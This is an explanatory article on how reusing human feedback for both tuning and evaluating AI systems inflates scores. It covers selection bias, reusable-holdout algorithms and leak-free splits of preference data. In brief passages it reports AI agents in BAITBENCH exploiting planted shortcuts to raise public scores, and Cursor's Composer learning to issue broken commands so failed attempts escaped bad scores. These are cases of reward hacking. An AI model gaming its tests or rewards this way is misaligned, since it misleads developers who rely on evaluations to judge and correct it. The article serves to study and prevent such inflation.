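# Avoiding circularity when human feedback both tunes and evaluates AI systems

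## How human feedback comes to be used twice

Human feedback on an AI system consists of the ratings, comparisons, corrections and votes that people give on its outputs. Developers use it to tune the system, which means making any change in response to it, whether to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its prompt (its standing instructions), or its stored examples, memory or settings. They also use it to evaluate the system, by counting how often people approve of the changed version's outputs. Careful human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers often use the same judgements for both purposes, or collect both sets from the same people. The evaluation is then partly circular, because developers have already adjusted the system to suit those judgements or those people, and the score can overstate how much the system has improved.

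### What people give, and where it goes

A rating attaches a value to a single output. It may be a number, as on the scale of 1 to 10 in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), or a thumbs up or thumbs down. A comparison puts two or more outputs in order. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. Votes on public chatbot leaderboards usually take this form. Developers often choose comparisons because people seem to find them easier than absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, that people struggled in first trials to give consistent fine-grained numbers.

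A correction carries more information because the person edits the answer or supplies the right one. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) separates corrections from guidance, such as an instruction or a critique, and from implicit feedback, which developers infer from what users do. Someone who rephrases a request or points out a mistake has judged the previous answer, probably without meaning to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts such follow-up messages as negative feedback.

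The best-known route for feedback leads into the weights. Ziegler and colleagues showed paid labelers four candidate texts at a time and asked for the best. On these choices they trained a reward model, a model that predicts how highly people would rate a response. (Reward models more commonly learn from preference pairs.) They then adjusted the policy, the language model that writes the responses, by reinforcement learning, so that it earned high scores from the reward model. The policy was to maximise

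$$r - \beta\,(\log p - \log q)$$

where r is the reward model's score for a response, p the probability that the policy gives to that response, and q the probability that the original, untuned model gives to it. The second term is a penalty that holds the policy close to the original model, and β sets its strength. The penalty helps to keep the text coherent. Everything else the formula has to offer about quality comes through r, which learned it from the labelers' picks.

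The software company Cursor runs this loop in production. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases new weights as often as every five hours.

Developers can also use feedback to revise the prompt without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* documents a tool that used Good/Bad ratings and written critiques to produce a revised prompt; OpenAI had scheduled the version that worked from stored datasets to close on 30 November 2026. Many teams do the same by hand. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) gives the example of an apartment-leasing assistant, whose developers read around fifty failing conversations, label what went wrong, rewrite the prompt, score it again, and repeat. Lee and Kahng (2025)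 interviewed five practitioners for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* and found a similar cycle; one practitioner had spent two months doing nothing but adjusting prompts.

A third place is memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, kept a model's weights fixed and gave it an external store of notes. After a failed task the agent received the correct sequence of actions, wrote a rule from it, and could search for that rule when a similar customer appeared. (An automatic checker stood in for the human reviewer.)

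Finally, feedback is used when developers rely on it to choose between existing versions, even if nobody edits anything in response. In the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models for a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, and found none good enough to replace the model in use. A later release did well enough in A/B tests, which show different versions to different users. GitHub checks how often users accept or hide suggestions before it decides what to ship, and it used the same measures to announce the new release, reporting that acceptance rose 26.5% and hiding fell 25.6%.

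### Why a test set stops being one

The standard defence against circular evaluation in machine learning is to divide the data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* states the rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." In practice developers need three parts. They make candidates with the training set, choose among them with the validation set, and score only the final choice on the test set. The test set works as long as it is held-out data, meaning data that influenced no decision about the system it scores.

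The last condition is easy to break without noticing. OpenAI's documentation tells developers to repeat the optimisation on each new prompt, and every repeat gives them another look at the examples they use for scoring. *Datasets*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, asks students what is wrong with training on one set, checking the test set after each round, and using the results to choose the next change of settings. The model never trains on the test examples, but the developer keeps the changes that happen to improve its score on them, and after enough rounds the model fits their peculiarities. The lesson says that validation and test sets "wear out" in this way and recommends collecting fresh data. Machine learning competitions had the same problem well before chatbots, because entrants could submit repeatedly against one fixed holdout, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout*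 (2015) describes.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, gives an example from a project to recognise songs in live recordings. Suppose the test shows that the system often confuses two songs. The developer listens to both, adds a feature for rhythm, moves a threshold and runs the test again. Meiklejohn writes, "The holdout labels never entered gradient descent. They still changed the system." The labels affected the system through the developer, who read the errors and acted on them. Stopping work once the score looks acceptable is a milder version of the same thing. Meiklejohn says the recordings remain useful for training, debugging and unrelated questions, but can no longer be used to confirm the system whose design they influenced, or any later version that inherits the design.

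A test set loses its value especially quickly in prompt work, because an edit takes seconds and the errors are in plain language. Lee and Kahng argue that this speed makes the old separation of test data from tuning a hindrance, and that the prompt and test set should grow together, with each failure added to the set and each revision tested against it. This is a good way to check that old faults have not returned, but a poor way to estimate how often the system will fail on questions nobody has looked at, because the developer wrote the prompt with the collected failures in view. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026), a study of software that detects lost information, separates the two uses by requiring that a repair be evaluated only on test sets written after it.

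OpenAI's leasing guide reserves about 40% of the expert-marked examples for a single final run of the automated judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. But it sets out no such reserve for the prompt that the judge will grade. Having a machine edit the prompt does not help either. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve models against a public test score, and in 57.1% of runs the agents exploited planted shortcuts whose gains did not carry over to a hidden set.

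### Reusing the data and reusing the measure

The problem discussed so far is data reuse, which means scoring a system on the same pieces of feedback that its developers used to tune or choose it. This is a statistical problem, and fresh data fixes it. Measure reuse means scoring a system on new feedback from the same raters, rubric or judge it was tuned to satisfy. This is a problem of validity, because the score may accurately estimate that source's verdicts and still be a poor guide to the system's quality. More feedback from the same source only makes the estimate more precise.

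Data reuse can be as simple as a duplicated row. HelpSteer3-Preference is a public collection of preference pairs with a training part and a validation part. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, after some filtering, about 918 of the roughly 1,553 validation rows (59%) were identical to rows in the training part. A model trained on the first part and tested on the second would have been scored largely on pairs it had already seen. The study deleted the overlapping rows, which is enough to fix this problem.

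Using the same tasks for feedback and evaluation is sometimes reasonable, though. Tablan and colleagues ran the same 97 banking tasks four times while the agent's memory filled with corrections, and with one model the number solved rose from 9 on the first pass to 23 on the fourth. They considered whether the agent was just caching answers, but argue that its memory holds general rules, that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that a second model also did better when it read the first one's notes. I think that answer is sufficient for a bank whose customers keep bringing the same problems.

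The question remains open for a bank that is likely to face new problems, and Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure performance on unseen types of task. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) fills that gap in its own setting by testing an agent's stored tips on held-out tasks.

Ziegler and colleagues' study is an early case of measure reuse. They trained their model on judgments from labelers supplied by the contractor Scale AI, then had Scale's labelers follow the same instructions to compare summaries of 1,024 test articles from each of two datasets. Both the articles and the votes were new. The labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news stories. Yet the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on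 Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news stories. Copying keeps a summary accurate, which the labelers were instructed to reward. It is also quick to check, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for little besides copying.

The researchers wrote that evaluating a model with the same set of people who trained it is "perilous", because success "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about". They found the problem through a different measure, a count of copied sentences. Having the same people evaluate another thousand articles would not have revealed it.

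Using the same feedback for training and evaluation is arguably not always a fault. If the raters are the people the system exists to serve, pleasing them seems to be the goal. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But that condition can fail, as it did in their own work. Their team at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, and training then produced a model that issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those attempts were discarded instead of receiving a bad score.

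### An invented help desk

In an invented example, a company collects its assistant's answers to 400 different customer questions, and ten raters mark 40 answers each as acceptable or not. The team studies 300 of the marked answers and uses what it learns to write 20 candidate prompts. To choose among them, it has the assistant answer the other 100 questions under each prompt, and the same raters mark the new answers. The team picks the prompt with the most acceptable answers and reports that prompt's score on the same 100 questions.

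The 300 questions are a training set and the 100 are a validation set, so there is no test set, even though nobody did anything that looks like cheating and "300 for development, 100 held out" would satisfy many readers. The winning prompt probably came first partly on merit and partly by luck with these questions and marks. Its score is therefore likely to be too high, by an amount that depends on the numbers of candidate prompts and questions. This is data reuse, and testing the winning prompt on another 100 questions would fix it.

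The same ten raters would still mark those questions. Suppose several of them dislike any answer longer than a paragraph. Their marks on the first 300 lead the team towards prompts that produce short answers, and they then give those short answers high marks on the next 100. Customers with complicated problems may be no better off, and more marks from the same ten people would not reveal it.

The team's next step depends on what it means by "better". It may mean only that the new prompt beats the old one on these 100 questions, which is worth knowing if they make up most of the help desk's traffic. Even then, the team should run both prompts again and collect fresh marks, because it used the existing marks to pick the winner.

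More likely, the team wants to make a generalisation claim, which says that the result will hold for cases not yet seen. To support that claim for new questions, the team needs to test on questions that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider population is more uncertain, and two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly across that population.

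The team needs marks from new raters who took no part in the original 400 or in choosing among the 20 prompts. Raters often disagree. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time and with Scale's labelers 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Only one person marked each original help desk answer, so the team cannot tell whether low marks came from a strict rater or a hard batch of questions.

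A claim about users next month needs still more evidence. Products and prices change, and customers bring different questions. They also judge an answer by whether it solved their problem, which a rater reading a transcript can only guess at. To test this claim, the team has to choose a frozen configuration, a complete recorded version of the assistant that stays unchanged until the test is over, and then collect outcomes from real users as they arrive. The original 400 answers can't replace this test, however the team splits them, because the company collected all of them before the new prompt existed.

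## Why scores on reused feedback come out too high

The help desk team used the same 100 questions to pick the winning prompt and to report its score, so part of that score was probably luck. Statisticians call this excess "selection bias" or the "winner's curse", and a short calculation gives its expected size.

### The winner's luck

Take the simplest case, in which all 20 prompts are equally good and the raters would, in the long run, approve 70% of the answers from each. Over 100 answers, a prompt's score will miss 70% by a few points in one direction or the other. The standard error gives the typical size of the miss:

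$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

Here p is the true approval rate and n is the number of ratings, and the formula gives 4.6 percentage points. With 100 ratings, the errors follow a bell curve fairly closely, so each score behaves like 70% plus 4.6 points times a random draw from the standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one).

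A single draw averages zero, so the score of a prompt that the team chose in advance is right on average. The highest of 20 draws averages about 1.87. Since the team reports the highest score,

$$\text{expected excess} = m_k \times \text{SE}$$

where k is the number of candidates and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. For the help desk this comes to about 8.5 points. The team would typically report 78% or 79% for a prompt whose real approval rate is 70%. If the old prompt is just as good and the team scored it only once, the report would announce an improvement of about 8.5 points that does not exist. The same arithmetic is at issue in the dispute over companies that tried out several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public voting leaderboard.

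The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 100 ratings per candidate, it is 2.6 points for the best of two, 5.3 for the best of five and 11.5 for the best of 100. It also shrinks slowly as ratings are added, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of ratings. To cut the excess from 8.5 points to 2, the team would need about 1,800 ratings for each of the 20 prompts, or some 36,000 in all. Marking the winner's answers to 100 fresh questions takes far less work and removes the bias completely, although the new score still has a standard error of 4.6 points.

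The calculation so far treats the 20 scores as independent, but all the prompts answered the same 100 questions. An easy batch raises every score together. That shared part of the luck cannot affect which prompt wins, and it averages zero, so only the luck peculiar to each prompt adds to the excess. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

$$\text{expected excess} = m_k \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

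and at a correlation of 0.5 the help desk's excess falls from about 8.5 points to about 6.

Real prompts also differ in quality. Suppose their true approval rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors in their scores are independent. The winner then scores about 10 points above the average prompt, of which about 3 points are real and 7 are luck. Luck has the larger share because its variance is 21, compared with 9 for quality. The team probably still got a better prompt than it would have by picking at random, but it can't use the same scores to measure how much better.

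If one prompt is far better than the others, luck seldom determines which one scores highest. With one prompt at 85% and nineteen at 70%, the winning score is too high by only about one point on average. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, likewise found that in simulations with 1,000 candidates, only one of which had a real advantage, the bias shrank as that advantage grew.

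### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

The help desk team wrote all 20 prompts before it saw any scores on the 100 questions. Developers more often use earlier scores on the same questions to shape each new prompt. Lucky scores then influence later prompts, and the effects of luck can add up.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a score. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label as random as a coin flip, so no rule could predict the label correctly more than half the time. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, took the 500 strongest, and combined them into one rule. This rule appeared to be more than 63% accurate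 on the holdout set.

Each of the 500 attributes had matched the holdout labels slightly by chance, and the combined rule added up those small matches. Reporting the best of 10,000 useless rules fixed in advance would have inflated the score by only about 2 points on average, compared with the 13 points that came from combining attributes.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an even simpler attack on a competition with hidden yes/no labels. The attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. The final list's excess grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, while the excess of the best of k fixed candidates grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Going from 20 tries to 80 doubles the majority vote's excess and raises the best candidate's by about 30%. A developer unintentionally does something similar by testing many small instructions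 one at a time and combining all those that seemed to raise the score into a single prompt.

The formula for the best of k doesn't cover such cases, but Russo and Zou proved a bound that covers any way of choosing:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

The symbol σ describes how widely single ratings can vary, and 0.5 is large enough for any yes/no mark. I is the mutual information between the choice and the measured scores, or the extent to which chance variation in the scores determines which candidate the developer reports. If the team had settled on a prompt beforehand, or had chosen it with separate data, both I and the bias would be zero. I reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of k, when chance alone decides the winner, so that every candidate would be equally likely to win if the team collected the ratings again.

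For the help desk, I is at most ln 20, or about 3.0, so the bound is 0.5 × √(2 × 3.0 / 100), or about 12 points. This is looser than the 8.5 points from the direct calculation, but it holds whether or not the prompts are equally good and however their errors correlate.

The bound also helps to distinguish harmless choices from harmful ones. If the team throws out half of its prompts because they cost too much to run, it adds nothing to I because it uses no marks. Russo and Zou prove a similar result for a common step in biology, where researchers first discard measurements that hardly vary and then look for high averages. With normally distributed data, the first step doesn't bias the second.

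In adaptive work, each round adds to the total information used. Suppose the team runs ten rounds, each time scoring four edits on the same 100 questions and keeping the best. It scores only 40 prompts, but it could have ended up with any of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The information I can then be as high as 13.9, which raises the bound to 26 points. The real bias would probably be much smaller, but the bound offers little protection, since it would allow a prompt with a true approval rate of 70% to score 96% on average. If a developer reads the failing answers as well as the scores, the number of possible prompts could be much larger, which would raise the bound further.

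The square root also appears when developers train a model on preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, liken that training to choosing among draws from a normal distribution using only noisy comparisons. They find that the real improvement available from M comparisons grows only with the square root of log M, even if developers don't limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

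### Two algorithms for reusing a test set

One response to adaptive reuse is to put an algorithm between the developer and the test set, so that each query reveals less. Dwork and colleagues' version is Thresholdout, also called the reusable holdout. The developer may study the training set freely but never sees the holdout set. For each candidate, Thresholdout goes through these steps:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
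2. If the gap between the averages is below a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
3. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues proved that if the holdout set is large enough and the budget has not run out, every answer is, with high probability, within a chosen tolerance of the truth, however the developer comes up with the candidates. Most queries reveal almost nothing about the holdout set, so the number of queries can grow exponentially with its size, as long as few candidates trigger step 3. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from building a rule that fitted the holdout set.

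The help desk doesn't have a "large enough" set of ratings for the theorem to apply. To get all 20 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of one, the team would need about 1.1 million ratings under the theorem. If the team instead fixed its 20 prompts in advance and scored them all, it would need about 335 ratings per prompt for the same accuracy, according to a standard inequality that Blum and Hardt quote.

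Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and they added less noise in their own experiment. But they had 10,000 holdout examples. Suppose that for each new prompt, the help desk's raters marked answers to 300 training questions and 100 holdout questions. The training and holdout averages would typically differ by about 5 points by chance. With a threshold of 3 points, noise would soon use up the budget, while a threshold of 10 points would miss most of the errors that worry the team.

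Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is for competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their best result. It works as follows:

1. It stores the best score it has published so far.
2. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set step, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old score again.

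Entrants therefore cannot learn from small changes in their scores. In the version that Blum and Hardt recommend for real competitions, the step adjusts to about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tried their random-answers attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The published score quickly drifted away from the true score under the ordinary design used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, but stayed close to it under the Ladder.

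The Ladder guarantees only that the best published score is near the true quality of the best submission. The error is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for k submissions and n labels. With 20 prompts and 100 ratings this is 0.42, or 42 points, before multiplying by a constant that the formula leaves out. Getting it down to 10 points would take about 12,000 ratings. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the required number rises in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Five colleagues who each query their own copy of the Ladder would need five times as many ratings.

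A more basic reason the Ladder wouldn't help the help desk much is that it protects against adaptive reuse, whereas the team's 8.5-point excess comes from plain selection. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even when developers fix every candidate in advance. If the team fed its 20 prompts through the Ladder, the final published score would be within about one step of the highest raw score, so most of the excess would probably remain. A team with a few hundred ratings does better to collect fresh ratings for the winner.

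### Why heavily reused benchmarks have held up

Thousands of researchers have tuned models against the same popular benchmarks for years, yet larger, later studies have found much less overfitting than the theory suggests. The 2014 paper that began this line of theory, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, had reported that fresh data in Kaggle competitions "frequently reveals significant overfitting".

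In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

The pattern of these losses suggests that years of test set reuse did not cause them. Reuse should have hurt the newest models most, because their designers had the longest history of test scores to learn from. But the best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods lost over 12 points. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures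 were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test set.

Kaggle allows a cleaner test, because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public score throughout the competition and their private score only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In all but one of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the scores agreed closely across submissions as a whole. The gaps were somewhat larger among the top 10% of submissions, whose entrants had the most to gain from fitting the public part, but the effect was typically below one percentage point.

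The size of the test sets explains much of this. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine learning test sets usually hold at least ten thousand examples, and ImageNet's holds 50,000. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 50,000 examples is about 0.2 points. Even the best score among 1,000 equally good models would exceed their true accuracy by only about 0.6 points on average.

A few hundred ratings offer no such protection. The competitions in which Roelofs and colleagues found unusually large gaps include three with public sets of 90, 209 and 400 examples. In most of the others, the organisers had not split the data at random. Small sets do not always cause visible trouble, since competitions with 50, 180 and 300 public examples did not have unusually large gaps. But the help desk's set of 100 questions is much closer in size to the sets in these competitions than to ImageNet.

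Another proposed reason is that a test set is harder to overfit when each example has many possible labels, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues. ImageNet has a thousand possible labels, while approval ratings of "acceptable" or "not acceptable" have only two and so benefit least from this effect.

The explanation based on similarity between models carries over better to human feedback. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this explanation, and it fits the correlation formula above. If all the candidates fail on the same examples, their scores rise and fall together, so luck does little to put one ahead of the others. At a correlation of 0.9, the help desk's excess would be only about 2.7 points. Twenty prompts for one underlying model probably share many failures. But human raters judge each new answer afresh,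 whereas an image label stays the same for every model. A rater may approve one answer and reject a nearly identical one an hour later, and the model may word its answers differently on every run. This noise is separate for each prompt, so it lowers the correlation.

Blum and Hardt suggest that restraint also matters. An analyst who uses the holdout set only to check whether the latest version clearly beats the previous best is, in effect, running the Ladder algorithm by hand. Whether a small team gets this benefit depends on its habits, and the benefit may disappear when the team hands the work to software. According to Prasad and colleagues, Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* includes an attack used to climb a public leaderboard.

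One task in Prasad and colleagues' experiment with AI agents used coin flips for every label, so no real gain was possible. In the runs that their automated judges classed as cheating, the median accuracy was 25 points higher on the public set than on the hidden one. In the other runs, the median gap was half a point. The agents could also read the public labels directly, so repeated scoring accounts for only part of the 25-point gap.

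An automatic search for good training settings can report an inflated score and still make a sensible choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) measures how often such searches end with settings that do worse on outside data than ones they had already found. In about 60% of runs, this did not happen at all.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation by training 36,000 models. For each type of model, they tried 30 random settings and picked the best once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, with a pool of 60,000 images, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with a pool of only 2,767 examples. They chose the settings at random, without using results from earlier trials, and they acknowledge that step-by-step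 tuning by hand could produce larger gaps.

The rankings barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set. The order stayed the same on three of their five benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places. Hardt's book recommends using the test set to rank models. These results support that rule if it is read carefully, as applying only to the rankings and not to the scores themselves.

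But the ranking is reliable only if every candidate gets the same advantage. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model at a time on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of 40 models overtook a rival that had ranked above them. The help desk team creates the same unfair advantage if it compares the best of 20 prompts with an old prompt that it scored once.

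## Splitting preference data so that the test is separate

A held-out set removes selection bias only if it is separate from the data that shaped the system. Developers often shuffle their preference pairs and set a fifth aside for testing. This usually fails to separate the two sets, because many pairs in one share a response, a prompt or a rater with pairs in the other.

### Why a random split of pairs leaks

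Suppose a developer collects four responses to each of 100 prompts, and one rater per prompt labels all six possible pairs. The developer shuffles the 600 pairs, trains a reward model on 480 and tests it on the other 120.

If a held-out pair compares responses A and B, response A also appears in two other pairs, one with C and one with D. The chance that both of those are in the test set is only about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so A appears in at least one training pair 96% of the time. The same is true of B. The reward model has therefore been trained on nearly all the responses it is tested on, including how they compared with others.

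The training labels often determine the held-out order as well. If the rater put A above C and C above B, then A must be above B, as long as the rater is consistent. There is no such chain when A and B are neighbours in the rater's ranking, as they are in three of the six pairs. In two pairs, one response lies between them, and both comparisons in the chain are in the training set 64% of the time. The best and worst responses have several chains between them, and at least one is entirely in the training set 89% of the time. Averaged over the six pairs, the training labels determine about 36% of the test answers. A program that followed these chains and guessed at random on the remaining pairs would score about 68% without reading the responses.

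The leak is worse when raters only pick the best of the four. That produces three pairs per prompt, all with the same winner, so having any one of them in the training set reveals the order of the others. For 96% of held-out pairs, at least one of the other two is in the training set.

Pairs from the same prompt caused a related problem during the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early family of instruction-following models. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Their validation set came from different customers than the training set, which probably helped them notice the overfitting.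 If they had split the pairs at random, the model might have scored well on validation by memorising.

### Responses, prompts and conversations

To prevent such leaks, the developer splits the data by a unit larger than the pair and keeps everything in a unit on the same side. The right unit depends on what the developer claims the model can generalise to, because the test has to hold out whatever the claim describes as new. A random split of pairs tests only whether the model can fill in missing comparisons between responses that raters have already partly compared. That is useful to a team that can't afford to label every pair, but few developers mean this when they report a reward model's accuracy.

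Splitting by response supports a claim about new answers to familiar prompts. The developer assigns each response to either the training set or the test set and discards every pair that has one response in each. This can discard most of the data. If a prompt has four responses and two go to each set, only two of the six pairs remain, one for training and one for testing. A stock answer, such as a standard refusal, should count as one response wherever it occurs.

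Another approach is to design the test so that remembering a response doesn't help. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles for each task, then wrote prompts that made each response in turn the right choice. A reward model that gave each response its own fixed score, whatever the prompt, would get exactly half of these comparisons right. The best of the 24 model configurations they tested got 70%.

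Most developers want their results to apply to new prompts, as the help desk team wants its results to apply to new customer questions. All the responses to a prompt, and all the pairs made from them, must then go in the same set. In the example, 80 prompts would go to training and 20 to testing. The test set would still have 120 pairs, but they would come from 20 prompts instead of about 74, so the score would be noisier if the model tends to get a prompt's pairs right or wrong together. Developers with few prompts can use grouped cross-validation, which rotates the prompts held out for testing.

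Near-duplicate prompts should be removed or grouped before the split. Customers ask the same question in slightly different words, and software sends the same template with one detail changed. Zhou and Li removed exact copies, then compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and kept one prompt from each group of close matches. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening passage, allowed at most 200 prompts per customer, and put each customer's prompts entirely in training, validation or testing. A developer who wants common questions to count for more can keep the duplicates and put each group entirely on one side of the split.

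To claim that results hold for new conversations, a developer must keep all the turns of a conversation in the same split, because each later turn includes the earlier ones as context. In PRISM, a public preference dataset, users rated answers from up to four models in the first turn and then continued with the model they had rated highest. The context for the second turn therefore normally includes the winning answer from the first. If the developer splits the data by turn, a second turn in the training set can reveal which answer won a first-turn comparison in the test set.

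### New raters

Even when the test prompts are new, the same people may have labelled both the training and test data. To claim that a reward model can predict the judgements of new raters, the developer has to test it on people whose labels were all left out of training.

Ouyang and colleagues split the InstructGPT preference data by labeler. They divided the team of about 40 contractors into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, then trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each group held out in turn. The models predicted held-out labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the groups they had trained on.

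The paper's appendix appears to swap these figures. It gives the "inter- and intra-group" accuracies as 72.4% and 69.6% "respectively", which would mean that the models predicted held-out labelers better than the labelers they were trained on. The main text describes both conditions explicitly and reports a small decrease for held-out labelers. Models should also be more accurate on labelers whose data they were trained on, so the main text is almost certainly right.

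The drop of 2.8 points is about an eighth of the models' advantage over guessing, which suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labelers shared. But the held-out labelers belonged to the same team. They had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in the same chat room. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well the models predict the preferences of another member of that team, and much weaker evidence about customers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited separate labelers from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the original team did, but that comparison tested the finished models rather than the reward models.

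At the help desk, each of the ten raters marked 40 different answers, so holding out two raters also holds out 80 questions. The result, however, depends heavily on which two raters the team picks. Where many raters judge the same prompts, testing on new raters and new prompts together requires setting aside a lot of data. If the developer holds out a fifth of each, 64% of the labels remain for training and only 4% combine a new rater with a new prompt. The other 32% have a new rater or a new prompt but not both, so they belong in neither the training set nor the test set. The developer can still score them separately to find out whether new raters or new prompts cause more errors.

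### What reward models memorise

A dataset also carries traces of how its creators built it, and a reward model can learn these instead of learning what makes a good answer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset. Each user's pairs went into 20 of the subsets and stayed out of the other five. For every pair, the researchers then calculated

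$$\text{memorisation} = \bar{p}_{\text{seen}} - \bar{p}_{\text{unseen}}$$

where $\bar{p}_{\text{seen}}$ is the average probability that the models gave to the user's actual choice when the pair was in their training data, and $\bar{p}_{\text{unseen}}$ is the average when it was not. The difference is near zero for a pair that the models get right either way, and near one for a pair that they get right only after training on it. Verhoeven and colleagues split the data by user so that one person's tastes could not leak from training into testing.

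The experiment used two datasets. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs, with answers from 21 language models. The English part of COMMUNITY has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs. One model wrote all of COMMUNITY's answers, and users only picked the best of four, so splitting its pairs at random would cause the worse of the two leaks described earlier.

Verhoeven and colleagues next looked for features of the pairs that predicted memorisation. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which model wrote each answer. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of the models that people tended to like, and relied on it when scoring unseen pairs. They did much worse on pairs where the user preferred an answer from an unpopular model, unless they had trained on those pairs.

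COMMUNITY contains no such clue, since all its answers come from one model. On this dataset, the reward models memorised the choices of users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to reach less educated people. The reward models never received anyone's education level, so they must have picked up the difference from the prompts and choices. Verhoeven and colleagues found no matching difference in topics or in command of English.

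The experiments may overstate the size of these effects. The main ones trained a small model, with one billion parameters, for three passes over the data, although its accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one. The extra passes probably increased memorisation. A reduced version of the experiment with a model three times as large gave similar results. The researchers also tested their analysis of the features on a random fifth of the pairs, the kind of split that leaks, so the features may explain memorisation less well than they appear to.

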